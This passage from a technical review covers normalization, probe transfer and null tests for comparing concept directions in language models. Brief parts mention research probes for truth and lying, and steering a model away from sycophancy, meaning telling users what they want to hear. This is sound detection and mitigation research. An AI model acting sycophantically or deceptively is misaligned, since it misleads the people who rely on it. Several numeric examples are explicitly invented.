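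Laurito and colleagues argue that the random word doesn't cancel when a probe uses the difference between the prompts in a pair, even though both prompts contain it. The model also represents combinations of the word and the answer, they argue, which makes the offset between positive and negative endings depend on the word. A mean over the whole dataset can't remove an offset that varies by word. They used the cluster means only in training and applied the earlier normalization to the test data, so the improvement came from finding a better direction. Because the method also rescales each coordinate, the result doesn't isolate the effect of centring. Small clusters are also a risk, because the algorithm allowed clusters of only five pairs, and five positive-ending prompts can't contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

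### When centring doesn't restore transfer

If an offset is the only reason a probe fails in a new context, centring should fix it. Luu and Tuchinov (2026), in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, tested this on brain scans from 17 public datasets. They computed activations or other features with eight methods, most of them neural networks, and trained probes to recognize four types of MRI scan. Within a dataset, accuracy averaged over the scan types was 0.84–0.97, compared with 0.25 for chance. On a dataset left out of training, it fell to 0.44–0.55 for six of the methods, and to 0.69 and 0.72 for the other two.

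They then centred each dataset in two ways, once on the mean of all its scans and once on the average of its class means, which requires labels. Neither version significantly changed transfer for any method, and the two results agreed to within 0.01. Differences in the mix of scan types between datasets therefore can't explain why centring failed. Transfer was better where the directions that separate the scan types agreed more closely between datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.60. Luu and Tuchinov conclude that the datasets encode the scan type along different directions, which subtracting a mean can't correct.

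The best method's gain of 0.06 was not significant, but the test had only ten held-out datasets with more than one scan type, so it could have missed a small benefit. The networks processed images, and language models may behave differently.

Centring helped with one other label in the same study, the patient's sex. It raised transfer from 0.51 to 0.61 for 26 simple image measurements, where chance was 0.50. Two of the neural networks gained 0.03 to 0.06, which was not significant, and the rest hardly changed. An offset therefore accounted for part of the failure with some features and labels, but for little of the failure to recognize scan types in the same datasets.

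## Remedies that rescale individual coordinates or the covariance

Whole-vector remedies don't change the size of one coordinate relative to another, so an outlier coordinate can still determine the result of a comparison. Standardization addresses this by dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation. Analysts can also delete the largest coordinates, adjust for the full covariance, weight coordinates using the model or compare ranks. Each method rests on an assumption about how much a coordinate should count, and a wrong assumption can create agreement or disagreement that wasn't there before.

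### Standardization by coordinate

Standardization replaces coordinate i of an activation with

z_i = (h_i − μ_i) / σ_i,

where μ_i and σ_i are that coordinate's mean and standard deviation over some sample. In a mean-difference direction the means cancel, which leaves δ_i/σ_i.

In an earlier made-up example, two directions had perpendicular ordinary parts of length 1, and an outlier value of 3 in both raised their cosine to 0.90. Suppose the outlier coordinate's standard deviation is 30 times that of the other coordinates. Relative to them, the 3 shrinks to 0.1, and the cosine becomes

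(0 + 0.1 × 0.1) / (1 + 0.1²) ≈ 0.01

Standardization also corrects the opposite error. In the example where the ordinary parts were identical and the outliers were 3 and −3, it raises the cosine from −0.80 to 0.98.

Probe weights scale inversely to the activations, so they have to be multiplied by σ_i when the activations are divided by it. In the earlier example, a nearly constant coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.01 and a weight of 10 gave two otherwise perpendicular probes a cosine of 0.99. Multiplying by σ_i reduces the weight to 0.1 and the cosine to 0.01. Dividing by σ_i would increase the weight to 1,000 and make the error worse.

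### Shared or separate standard deviations

An analyst comparing two contexts must choose whether to estimate σ_i from one shared sample or from each context separately. A shared estimate rescales each coordinate by the same amount in both contexts, so a coordinate that varies more in one context will still vary more there after rescaling. Separate estimates remove that difference, so an analyst who uses them is assuming it is irrelevant.

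Suppose the difference between a true and a false statement is (1, −1) in context A and (1, −10) in context B, where the second coordinate is ten times as large in every example. Both coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 in A. (All the numbers in this subsection are made up.) Dividing each context's activations by that context's own standard deviations makes both differences (1, −1), so their cosine is 1. Dividing both by the standard deviations of an equal mix of the two contexts, 1 and 7.1, gives (1, −0.14) and (1, −1.41), whose cosine is 0.69. The raw vectors have a cosine of 0.77, so dividing by shared standard deviations doesn't undo a change in the scale of single coordinates.

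But using separate standard deviations for each context can also distort a valid comparison. Suppose the difference vector is (1, 1) in both contexts and every standard deviation is 1, except that the first coordinate's is 4 in B because B's texts cover more topics. Separate standardization gives (1, 1) and (0.25, 1), which have a cosine of 0.86. Dividing both vectors by the same standard deviations would keep the cosine at 1, since the original directions are identical.

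For two prompt formats at the same layer, shared standard deviations usually match the model's computation more closely than separate ones, because the next sublayer applies the same weights to both formats. The case for separate standard deviations is stronger when comparing two layers, because their weights differ. Pooling the contexts without first centring each one inflates the shared standard deviation wherever their means differ. If a coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 within each context and an offset of 10 between their means, its pooled standard deviation is 5.1, and dividing by it shrinks any concept in that coordinate about fivefold.

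*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) applies a shared ruler to a projection instead of to every coordinate. It compares a model's activations under two instructions using

z = u·(h − h̄) / s,

where u is a fixed unit vector, and h̄ and s are the mean activation and the standard deviation of the projections in one reference sample. All three stay the same under both instructions, so a difference in z can't come from a change of units.

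### Evidence that standardization helps

In the main historical test, Timkey and van Schijndel represented each of 1,894 words by its average activation over 200 to 500 sentences and checked whether the cosines between words matched people's similarity ratings in four datasets. Earlier work had found little or no match in the final layers when using raw activations from BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. Standardization improved the match in all layers except BERT's early ones, and late layers then matched the ratings about as well as middle layers, or better.

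Subtracting the mean alone also helped in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier coordinates vary widely and centring doesn't reduce their variance. The test used single words in models from 2018 and 2019, so it shows that large coordinates can hide similarity, but not that standardized concept directions are always more accurate.

Reblitz-Richardson measured the effect in newer models with the participation ratio (PR), the estimate introduced earlier of how many directions share the variance. If one axis has a variance of 100 and 99 others have a variance of 1 (made-up numbers), the ratio is about 3.9, compared with 100 if all the variances were equal. At content tokens, standardization changed the ratio as follows.

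| Model | Raw | Standardized |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 89 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 43 | 94 |

In Qwen and Llama, standardization spread the variance from little more than one axis to dozens of directions. At the control token before the reply, where outlier coordinates are small or absent, the ratio rose much less, from 8.6 to 13.5 in Qwen and from 10.3 to 14.2 in Llama.

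A higher ratio doesn't prove that the new comparison is more accurate, since standardized random noise would score higher still. Once all the variances are equal, the ratio depends only on the correlations between coordinates:

PR = d / (1 + (d − 1) · average squared correlation)

For Qwen, with 3,584 coordinates, a ratio of 39 corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.16. Standardization leaves these correlations in place.

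Reblitz-Richardson computed the standard deviations from a sample with the same format and token position, and left out sink tokens. Even one sink token can make the method fail. If ordinary tokens have a standard deviation of 1 in a coordinate and one token in 1,000 has a value of 1,000 there, the standard deviation rises to about 32. Dividing by it would almost erase that coordinate's contribution at ordinary tokens.

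### What standardization can damage

Standardization gives every coordinate the same amount of sampling noise. With n examples per class, the class means typically differ by chance by about √(2/n) standard deviations in each coordinate. With 100 examples per class and 4,096 coordinates, these chance differences form a vector of length about 9. If the concept shifts 100 coordinates by half a standard deviation each, the true difference is a vector of length 5. The measured difference vectors from two contexts with different texts would then have a cosine of about 0.23, even if both contexts represented the concept identically. With 2,000 examples per class, the cosine would be about 0.86. If both contexts use the same texts, they may also share the noise, which raises the cosine instead.

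Standardizing can also let one coordinate dominate the comparison if it is nearly constant in the reference sample but not in the target. If its standard deviation is 0.001 in the reference and its value changes by 0.1 in the target, the standardized change is 100. Setting a minimum for σ_i prevents this.

Standardization also shrinks a concept that causes much of a coordinate's variance. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, give the general formula for two classes of equal size, which for a single coordinate is

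σ_i² = v_i + δ_i²/4,

where v_i is the variance within the classes. However large δ_i is, the standardized difference δ_i/σ_i can't exceed 2. If two coordinates both have a within-class variance of 1 and the class means differ by 10 in the first and by 1 in the second, the standardized differences are 1.96 and 0.89. The first coordinate was ten times as important and is now about twice as important. Using within-class standard deviations avoids this, but requires labels. Estimating σ_i on neutral text helps only if the concept rarely varies there.

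### Carrying an activation from one layer to another

Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026), in *The Elephant in the Question*, used coordinate rescaling to move activations between layers. They studied models that produce both text and images. They took the activation of a word in a question, such as "animal" in a question about the biggest land animal, inserted it into a drawing request in place of the word "thing", and looked at what the model drew. To carry an activation h from layer ℓ to the insertion layer R, they computed

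v = μ_R + s_R · D(h − μ_ℓ) / ‖D(h − μ_ℓ)‖, with D = diag(σ_R / σ_ℓ)

The formula subtracts the mean of layer ℓ, rescales each coordinate to the spread it has at layer R, sets the length of the resulting vector to s_R, and adds the mean of layer R. Here s_R is the median distance of layer R's activations from their mean. The statistics come from plain text unrelated to the questions. Coordinate variances have a floor of 1% of the layer's median variance, so σ never falls below a tenth of its typical size.

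The coordinate formula did only slightly better than simpler methods. Averaged over three models and two tasks, it succeeded in 47% of test cases, compared with 45% for inserting the activation unchanged. In one task, the picture had to show an object that the question described without naming. The formula succeeded on 33 of 104 questions and the unchanged activation on 26, but all seven extra successes came from one model. In the other task, the picture had to show both meanings of an ambiguous word, and the unchanged activation did slightly better, succeeding on 154 of 240 sentences compared with 145 for the formula. On the validation data, which Braun and colleagues used to choose a method, the formula scored 48% and rescaling the whole centred vector by a single factor scored 46%. Most of the information in an activation therefore seems to transfer between these layers even when individual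 coordinates aren't corrected.

### Deleting coordinates or components

A blunter remedy is to delete the dominant coordinates. Reblitz-Richardson did this as a check on standardization, removing every coordinate with more than 5% of the variance. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, that threshold is about 200 times the average share, so coordinates just below it can still have a large influence. The same coordinates have to be removed in both contexts, including any that exceed the threshold in only one.

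Standardization and deletion can lead to opposite conclusions. One test measured how much of the refusal direction lay within the space spanned by three moral directions. After standardization, the refusal direction scored 0.20, above the controls at 0.10. After deletion, it scored 0.21, below the controls at 0.45 to 0.55. The two remedies also disagreed in Llama. When this happens, Reblitz-Richardson recommends changing the prompt format or token position instead of choosing between the remedies.

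Deleting an outlier coordinate also removes whatever information it encoded. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) tested how much task information these coordinates hold in small models fine-tuned on classification tasks, including GPT-2 and two Pythia models. Thresholding a single outlier coordinate was enough to perform a task with only a slight loss of accuracy. In such a model, deleting the outlier could remove the concept under study.

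Analysts can delete principal components instead of coordinates, but the right number varies by model. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top seven, and the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 still matched human judgments poorly. Removing only the first worked better in RoBERTa, but no number helped much in GPT-2. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that one or two components explain 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of models with very large activations, while models whose activations grow gradually need hundreds to explain as much. Deleting the same number from every model would therefore remove the outliers in some and useful content in others.

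### Whitening and the covariance

Standardization ignores correlations between coordinates. Whitening removes them as well, by multiplying the centred activation by the inverse square root of the covariance matrix Σ:

z = Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

As with standardization, probe weights transform the opposite way. The cosine between two whitened probes is

cos_Σ(v, w) = v·Σw / √((v·Σv)(w·Σw)),

which researchers call the Mahalanobis cosine. It reduces the influence of directions along which the activations barely vary, since these hardly affect a probe's scores.

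In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on several kinds of truth and lying in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested each probe on the other kinds. With Σ taken from the test data, the Mahalanobis cosine between a transferred probe and the target's own probe explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* extended the test to 24 datasets and two smaller models. The Mahalanobis cosine explained at least 93% of the variance in every condition, while the ordinary cosine explained between 6% and 72%.

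The same paper explains the close fit. With Gaussian scores, AUROC depends only on d′. If the classes are also balanced and the target's own probe is near-perfect, so does the Mahalanobis cosine:

cos_Σ ≈ d′ / √(4 + d′²)

AUROC and Mahalanobis cosine both level off as d′ grows, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line. At a d′ of 1, for example, AUROC is 0.76 and the cosine is 0.45. The fit weakened to 79% when the target direction was a mean difference instead of a trained probe, and to 83% with the within-class covariance instead of the total.

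The Mahalanobis cosine also equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target examples. It predicts transfer well because it measures nearly the same thing, but like transfer, it can mislead, since it will be high if both probes detect activation length instead of truth. Computing it requires labels in the target context for the second probe, and an analyst who has those labels can measure transfer directly.

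Two contexts should be whitened with a shared covariance, because whitening each with its own makes the spreads equal but can rotate one context relative to the other. Suppose two coordinates have a correlation of 0.9, and the second is ten times as large in context B as in context A. Separate whitening then rotates every vector in B by 27° relative to its counterpart in A, so the cosine between a concept's directions in the two contexts is 0.89 when it should be 1.

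Estimating the covariance is also harder than estimating single standard deviations. The deviations of 500 examples from their mean span at most 499 directions. In a space with 4,096 coordinates, the estimated variance is therefore zero in at least 3,597 directions, and the estimated covariance has no inverse. The penalty λ in the probe formula from *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* solves this by adding a constant to every variance. With a very small λ, the probe's direction approaches the part of δ that lies outside the variation within the classes. All training examples of a class have the same score along that part, so the classes look perfectly separated only because the sample is small. In all six combinations of three models and two concepts, the best probes had λ close to the average within-class variance per coordinate.

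The adjustment works better for reading a concept than for changing it. The best steering directions used a λ of 10 to 316 times the average variance, which puts them much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the best probe direction changed the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did when both had the same side effect on neutral text.

### Weights taken from the model

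Instead of estimating weights from a sample of activations, an analyst can take them from the model's parameters. Park and colleagues proposed doing so with the output weights. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, a language model's probability for the next token y depends on the product of two vectors:

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

Here λ(x) is the final activation for the text x, and γ(y) is the model's output vector for token y. Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse of A's transpose leaves all the probabilities unchanged but changes the cosines, so we can't tell from the model's predictions alone which cosine is correct.

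According to *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025), Park and colleagues settle the choice of inner product by also requiring it to be zero between concepts that can vary independently, which might include a word's language and its grammatical number. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) gives the version that researchers use in practice, which whitens the output vectors with their covariance Σ_γ over the vocabulary. Activations transform the opposite way, so the inner product of two activation directions a and b becomes a·Σ_γ b. A coordinate in which the output vectors hardly differ then contributes little to the inner product, however large its activations are.

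This metric is the same for every context and needs no sample of activations. But as *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) points out, Park and colleagues define it on fixed output vectors, not on representations that depend on the input. At a middle layer, dozens of later sublayers use the activation before the output weights do, and they may rely on coordinates that the output weights do not use.

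The gain γ of a normalization layer (a different quantity from the output vectors above) can provide coordinate weights from closer to the layer under study. Multiplying the activations from both contexts by the gain of the next sublayer's norm gives each coordinate the size it has when it reaches the sublayer, although the weight matrix that follows can still offset the gain.

Braun and colleagues also tried applying the model's final norm, with its gain, before inserting activations at layer R. The success rate fell to 14%, or to 18% when they corrected the length. The final norm's output doesn't match the input an earlier layer normally receives, so this result is a reason to avoid mixing layers. It isn't evidence against using a sublayer's own gain to compare two contexts.

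### Rank-based similarity

Spearman correlation replaces each coordinate's value with its rank among the vector's coordinates and correlates the ranks. An outlier can't rank higher than first, however large it is. In vectors of 4,096 coordinates, a coordinate that ranks first in both vectors adds only about 3/4,096, or 0.0007, to the correlation, compared with the 0.90 it added in the cosine example.

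Rank correlation needs no reference sample. In Timkey and van Schijndel's test, it improved the match with human judgments in every layer of every model, though often by less than standardization did. But it also ignores meaningful differences in size. If ten of 4,096 coordinates contain almost all of a concept direction and have the same large values in both contexts, while the other 4,086 contain only noise, the cosine is close to 1 but the rank correlation can be below 0.01.

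Rank correlation between similarity scores doesn't give the same protection. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, computed the cosine between an attention head's outputs for every pair of prompts, and used Spearman correlation to test whether pairs that shared a concept had higher cosines across formats. Ranking limits the influence of extreme cosines, but each cosine can still depend on a single outlier coordinate.

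### Why the coordinates are not arbitrary

Standardization, deletion and rank correlation all depend on which axes serve as coordinates. A random rotation of the residual stream would spread the outlier in the first example over all 4,096 coordinates. The coordinates would then have similar standard deviations, so standardization would leave the false cosine of 0.90 almost unchanged.

In principle, a transformer could use any set of axes for its residual stream. Every sublayer reads from and writes to the stream through weight matrices, which could absorb a rotation without changing the model's output, except that the normalization layers depend slightly on the coordinates. Yet Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found 20 to 60 outlier coordinates in a typical layer of a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. They also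 measured kurtosis, which is 3 for Gaussian values and higher when a few values are extreme. It was far above 3 in the original coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation, so the large values line up with the coordinates.

To find out why, they changed one part of the model at a time. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions equally didn't remove the outliers. They then trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the sublayers. It performed just as well, but the outliers disappeared from the stream and appeared in the coordinates that the sublayers used. When every read and write had a different rotation, the outliers almost vanished.

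Elhage and colleagues suspect, but don't claim to have proved, that the outliers come from the Adam optimizer, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) supports this explanation with evidence that optimizers making the same kind of adjustment along rotated axes produced fewer outliers. In a model trained with such an optimizer, coordinate remedies may have less to correct, and a dominant direction that does arise need not follow any single coordinate.

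### Which remedy removes which difference

The table shows what each remedy does to the four kinds of difference in h′ = c·s·D h + b. "Shared" means both contexts use the same statistics, and "separate" means each uses its own.

| Remedy | Common factor c | Factor by example s | Factor by coordinate D | Offset b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding sink tokens | No | Only the extreme cases | No | Only the part due to sink tokens |
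| Dividing by a typical norm | Yes, after centring | No | No | No |
| Unit length | Yes, after removing b | Yes, after removing b | No | No |
| Centring each context | No | No | No | Yes, if the shares of positives match |
| Standardization, shared | No | No | No, but limits outliers | No |
| Standardization, separate | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if the shares of positives match |
| Deleting coordinates | No | No | Only in the deleted coordinates | Only in the deleted coordinates |
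| Whitening, shared | No | No | No, but limits dominant directions | No |
| Whitening, separate | Yes | No | Equalizes spreads but can rotate directions | Yes, if the shares of positives match |
| Output weights or gain | No | No | No, but reweights coordinates | No |
| Rank correlation | Yes | Yes, between single activations without an offset | No, but limits outliers | No |

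## Tests that separate a scale artefact from a difference in content

A remedy can change the result of a comparison without showing whether the original result was wrong, and two remedies can lead to opposite conclusions. An analyst therefore needs tests that show why the results from two contexts differ or agree. Most of these tests reuse the activations, labels and frozen probe from the comparison.

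### Tests on a transferred probe

A norm-only test ranks the examples in each context by activation norm and computes the AUROC. If the AUROC is close to 0.5 in the target context, the probe can't have succeeded there by ranking examples by norm. If it is well above 0.5 in both contexts, or well below 0.5 in both, norm differences may explain some of the transfer.

The result of a norm-only test can depend on the token position. In *Fresh in memory*, the study of training order, the mean norm at one position was 15.43 for the dataset the model saw first and 16.14 for the one it saw later. That gap is 0.635 standard deviations, so the norm alone would separate the datasets with an AUROC of about 0.67 if the norms were Gaussian. At five other positions, the gap was at most 0.37 standard deviations, which would give an AUROC of at most about 0.60.

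A probe may not rely on activation norm even when norm alone clearly separates the classes. To test whether it does, the analyst can pair each positive example with a negative one of nearly the same norm and compute the AUROC on these pairs. If the AUROC is as high as before, the probe can separate the classes without a difference in norm.

If AUROC is as high in the target as in the source but accuracy is low, the threshold is probably misplaced. To confirm this, the analyst keeps the probe's weights, picks a new threshold on some labelled target examples and measures accuracy on the rest. For two Gaussian classes of equal size and spread, the best possible accuracy is Φ(d′/2). An AUROC of 0.98 corresponds to a d′ of 2.9, so accuracy should reach about 93%. If it does, only the threshold was wrong. Comparing the gap between the two classes' mean scores in the source and target then helps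 to distinguish a common scale factor from an offset, because only the scale factor changes the gap.

A high AUROC from a probe refit on the target's own activations shows that the labels are linearly readable there. A low AUROC is weaker evidence that they aren't, because the sample may be too small or widely varying norms may hide a usable direction. Repeating the refit with more examples and with unit-length activations checks both possibilities.

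Another test reproduces the suspected artefact by rescaling the source activations to match the target's norms, then applying the frozen probe. Only the norms have changed, so any loss of performance comes from them. Multiplying every activation by the ratio of the target's median norm to the source's shows the effect of a common factor. Giving each example a norm drawn at random from the target shows the effect of variation between examples. Drawing the norms separately for positives and negatives also includes any link between norm and label.

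If the rescaled source activations give results as poor as the target's, the norm difference is large enough to explain the failure. If they still give good results, something else must be involved. Adding the difference between the two mean activations to the source tests for an offset in the same way, and rescaling each source coordinate to its standard deviation in the target tests for differences in coordinate scale.

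### How much agreement to expect

Two estimates of the same concept direction never agree perfectly, because each comes from a limited sample. To find how high a cosine could be, the analyst splits the examples from one context into two random halves, computes a direction from each and takes the cosine between them. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) split its patients this way, then judged the cosine between its directions for false-negative cost and false-positive cost against the split-half value instead of against 1.

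Half a sample gives a noisier direction than the full sample, so the split-half cosine r is too low as a ceiling for full-sample directions. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) gives the standard correction for correlations, the Spearman-Brown formula. It also holds approximately for mean-difference directions with independent errors:

ρ = 2r / (1 + r)

Here ρ is the cosine to expect between two full-sized samples. Sampling error in contexts A and B then reduces the cosine between their directions:

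observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(ρ_A ρ_B)

For example, if the split-half cosine were 0.5 in both contexts, ρ would be 0.67. Two identical directions would then have an observed cosine of about 0.67, and an observed cosine of 0.60 would correspond to a true cosine of 0.90.

If both contexts use the same texts, the errors in the two directions aren't independent. Estimating one direction from the first half of the texts and the other from the second half avoids this. *From Stories to Features* (2026) did so for 1,036 concepts, with 500 stories per half for each end of a concept, such as warmth and coldness. In all three models, every concept was separated from its nearest neighbour by more than 2.4 times the estimated noise.

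Two halves of a dataset can share speakers as well as texts. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) computed emotion directions in a speech model from recordings of ten speakers and split the data by speaker. The anger directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.65, but anger in one half and surprise in the other had a cosine of 0.60. About a third of the apparent similarity between emotions had come from using the same voices for both.

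Here the directions for two different emotions have a cosine of 0.60, close to the split-half ceiling of 0.65. A cosine near the ceiling therefore doesn't show that two directions represent the same concept. An outlier coordinate can also produce a cosine this high, because it recurs in both halves and in both contexts.

### Random directions are too easy to beat

Analysts also need to know how high the cosine between unrelated directions can be. A null distribution gives the values to expect when there is no real relation. The simplest one uses random directions that are equally likely to point anywhere. With d coordinates, their cosines have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.016 for d = 4,096. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses this null for models with 2,560 to 4,096 coordinates and treats a cosine above 0.05 as more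 than three standard deviations from chance. (With 2,560 coordinates, it is about 2.5.)

The random-direction null is too easy to reject when a few coordinates hold most of the variance. Suppose the labels are random, so there is no concept to find, and one coordinate has 59% of the variance, as in Qwen2.5-7B. If two mean-difference directions each deviate by one standard deviation in that coordinate, their cosine is about 0.59 or −0.59, which is more than 30 standard deviations from chance under that null.

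The same weakness affects tests that remove a direction from the activations. Henry found that removing a concept direction eliminated 66% of the separation between the classes on average, about 2,550 times the median effect of removing a random direction. But a random direction accounts for only about 1/d of the separation, where d is the number of coordinates, so a ratio in the thousands mostly reflects the size of d. Henry also used only ten random directions per test. With B random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), or about 0.09 for ten, so no single test could reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

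### When a covariance-matched null saturates

A covariance-matched null draws random directions with the same covariance as the activations. One way to make such a direction is to centre the activations, multiply each by its own random number from a standard Gaussian, and add them up. The result has the activations' outlier coordinates and correlations but no systematic link to the labels.

Two such directions have a typical cosine of about 1/√PR, where PR is the participation ratio of the activations. This null is therefore useless when nearly all the variance lies along one axis. Reblitz-Richardson reports the following 95th percentiles for the cosine between two null directions.

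| Model | Participation ratio | 95th-percentile cosine |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 43 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | 0.995 |

In OLMo, the formula gives a typical cosine of 0.15, which is consistent with a 95th percentile of 0.26. In Qwen, the null directions are nearly all parallel or opposite, so even a cosine of 0.99 between two contexts wouldn't exceed the 95th percentile. Therefore, although the cosine of 0.90 between Qwen's "ethics" and "moral" directions falls below the null's 95th percentile, it isn't evidence that they are related or that they are unrelated.

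Reblitz-Richardson calls such a null saturated. The proposed fix is to recompute both the concept directions and the null after standardization. OLMo served as a check on the method because its activations don't have this problem. Its raw and standardized results led to the same conclusion.

### A null can contain the concept

Some nulls are hard to beat for a different reason. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Their steering direction was the average activation difference across 128 pairs of examples. They compared it with 320 directions from each of three nulls, scaling every direction to have the same side effect on neutral text. The real direction had a steering effect of 4.23.

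| Null | Standard deviation of cosine with the real direction | 95th-percentile cosine | 95th-percentile steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 0.014 | 0.024 | 2.35 |
| Random mixtures of the top eight principal components | 0.338 | 0.574 | 3.84 |
| Pair differences with random signs | 0.577 | 0.875 | 4.12 |

The last null reverses a random selection of the pair differences before averaging them. It often leaves the direction almost intact, although it is meant to remove the concept. If all 128 differences pointed the same way, every average would point exactly along the real direction or against it. Random signs would only shorten the average, and scaling it to a common strength would undo that. The real direction therefore has the most trouble outperforming this null when the concept is most consistent across pairs, and using more pairs doesn't help.

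Four of the 320 sign-randomized directions had a larger effect than the real one, and all four had a cosine above 0.80 with it. The resulting p-value was 0.016, above the preset limit of 0.01. That doesn't show that steering was unrelated to the concept, because those four were largely the same as the real direction. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting how closely the null directions align with the real one, which requires no further model runs.

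### Nulls built from mismatched tokens

An analyst can also build a null distribution from real activations by breaking only the pairing being tested. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that adjacent layers often add partly opposite vectors to the residual stream at the same token. The average cosine between these vectors was about −0.2 in five of seven model families. For random directions with 4,096 coordinates, even a cosine of −0.1 would be about six standard deviations from zero.

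A second null used outputs drawn independently from each layer's real distribution, which in effect pairs outputs from different tokens. This preserved each layer's offset, outlier coordinates and correlations. Against this null, a typical case of opposition was about three standard deviations from chance, so the effect still stood out, but less than it had against the random-direction null. Both nulls assume that the layers are independent, although each layer's input includes the previous layer's output, so neither shows what causes the opposition.

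When comparing concept directions across contexts, an analyst can use mismatched concepts, rather than mismatched tokens, as a control. This requires directions for several concepts in both contexts. If the truth direction in one context is no closer to the truth direction in the other than to the sentiment or topic direction there, the cosine between the two truth directions probably reflects something that all the directions share, such as an outlier coordinate.

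### Checking a known positive case

A low similarity is informative only if the same method gives a high similarity for concepts known to be related. Reblitz-Richardson ran into this problem when testing whether the refusal direction in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lies in the space spanned by three moral directions. The score was the share of a direction's length inside that space. As a positive case, a moral direction left out when building the space should score well above random directions.

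At the control token just before the model's reply, where refusal is determined, the left-out moral directions scored only 0.40 to 0.47, below the covariance-matched null's 95th percentile of 0.557. These directions are known to be related, so a low score for refusal at this token would not have been evidence that refusal is unrelated to them.

Standardization lowered the null only to 0.52, so outlier coordinates weren't the main cause. The participation ratio at this token is only 14.7, so a three-dimensional space captures about √(3/14.7) = 0.45 of a random direction's length. But a low ratio doesn't always make the test fail. GPT-OSS-20B also had a low ratio at its decision token, yet its positive case scored 0.53 against a null of 0.48. Checking whether the test works at a given position therefore requires running the positive case there.

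Reblitz-Richardson argues that a direct cosine between two directions remains usable at this token. In OLMo, the refusal direction and a direction for moral judgment had an absolute cosine of 0.10, compared with a null 95th percentile of 0.41. With a participation ratio of 14.7, roughly three in ten pairs of null directions would have a cosine that small, so the result does not support the paper's claim of active separation. It shows only that the test found no relation, and the test could have missed one with a cosine of 0.3.

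Luo and colleagues used steering towards French as a positive case, to check whether anything could pass their strict combination of tests. It passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so the sycophancy direction's failure wasn't inevitable.

### An invented audit across two prompt formats

Suppose an analyst trains a truth probe on bare statements (format A) and applies it to the same statements inside a chat (format B). The results below are made up.

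| Test | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe tested in A | 0.98 | 93% |
| Same probe tested in B | 0.90 | 55% |
| Same probe in B with a refitted threshold | 0.90 | 82% |
| Native refit in B | 0.98 | 93% |
| Norm only, in A | 0.51 | 51% |
| Norm only, in B | 0.52 | 51% |
| Probe on A's activations, all doubled in length | 0.98 | 56% |
| Probe on A's activations, with norms drawn from B | 0.97 | 56% |
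| Probe on B's activations, with A's mean and standard deviation in each coordinate | 0.97 | 91% |

The median norm is 50 in A and 100 in B. The norm-only results rule out the norm as the source of the transfer, and the native refit shows that truth is as readable in B as in A. Refitting the threshold raises accuracy from 55% to 82%, so a misplaced threshold causes most of the loss. Doubling the norm of A's activations produces almost the same drop, so a common scale factor is enough to explain this part of the loss.

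Variation in norm explains little of the fall in AUROC from 0.98 to 0.90, because giving A's activations the varied norms of B lowers it only to 0.97. Matching the coordinates' means and standard deviations between A and B raises AUROC from 0.90 to 0.97. The means can't affect AUROC, so differences in coordinate scale must account for most of the fall. Rescaling one coordinate at a time would show whether a single outlier coordinate is responsible.

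The analyst then compares mean-difference directions after standardization, using different halves of the statements for the two formats. The cosine is 0.76 between formats and 0.80 between halves of the same format. Both values come from half-sized samples, so the estimated true cosine is 0.76/0.80 = 0.95. The null's 95th percentile is 0.25, and the positive case, a truth direction from a second set of statements, reaches 0.70. The two formats therefore seem to share a truth direction, apart from the changes in scale.

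Other patterns of results lead to other readings:

| Transferred probe | Native refit | Further result | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC as in the source, low accuracy | High | A new threshold restores accuracy | Common scale or offset |
| Lower AUROC | High, or high at unit length | Source activations with the target's norms show the same loss | Scale varying by example |
| Lower AUROC, possibly below 0.5 | High | Matching or deleting a few coordinates restores AUROC | Outlier coordinate |
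| High AUROC | High | Norm alone ranks well in both contexts, and transfer falls when norms match | Label readable from length |
| Low AUROC after every rescaling | High | Cosine far below the split-half value, and a positive case passes | Different direction |
| AUROC near 0.5 | Near 0.5, even with more data and at unit length | Another concept is readable in the same target activations | Concept not linearly readable in the target |

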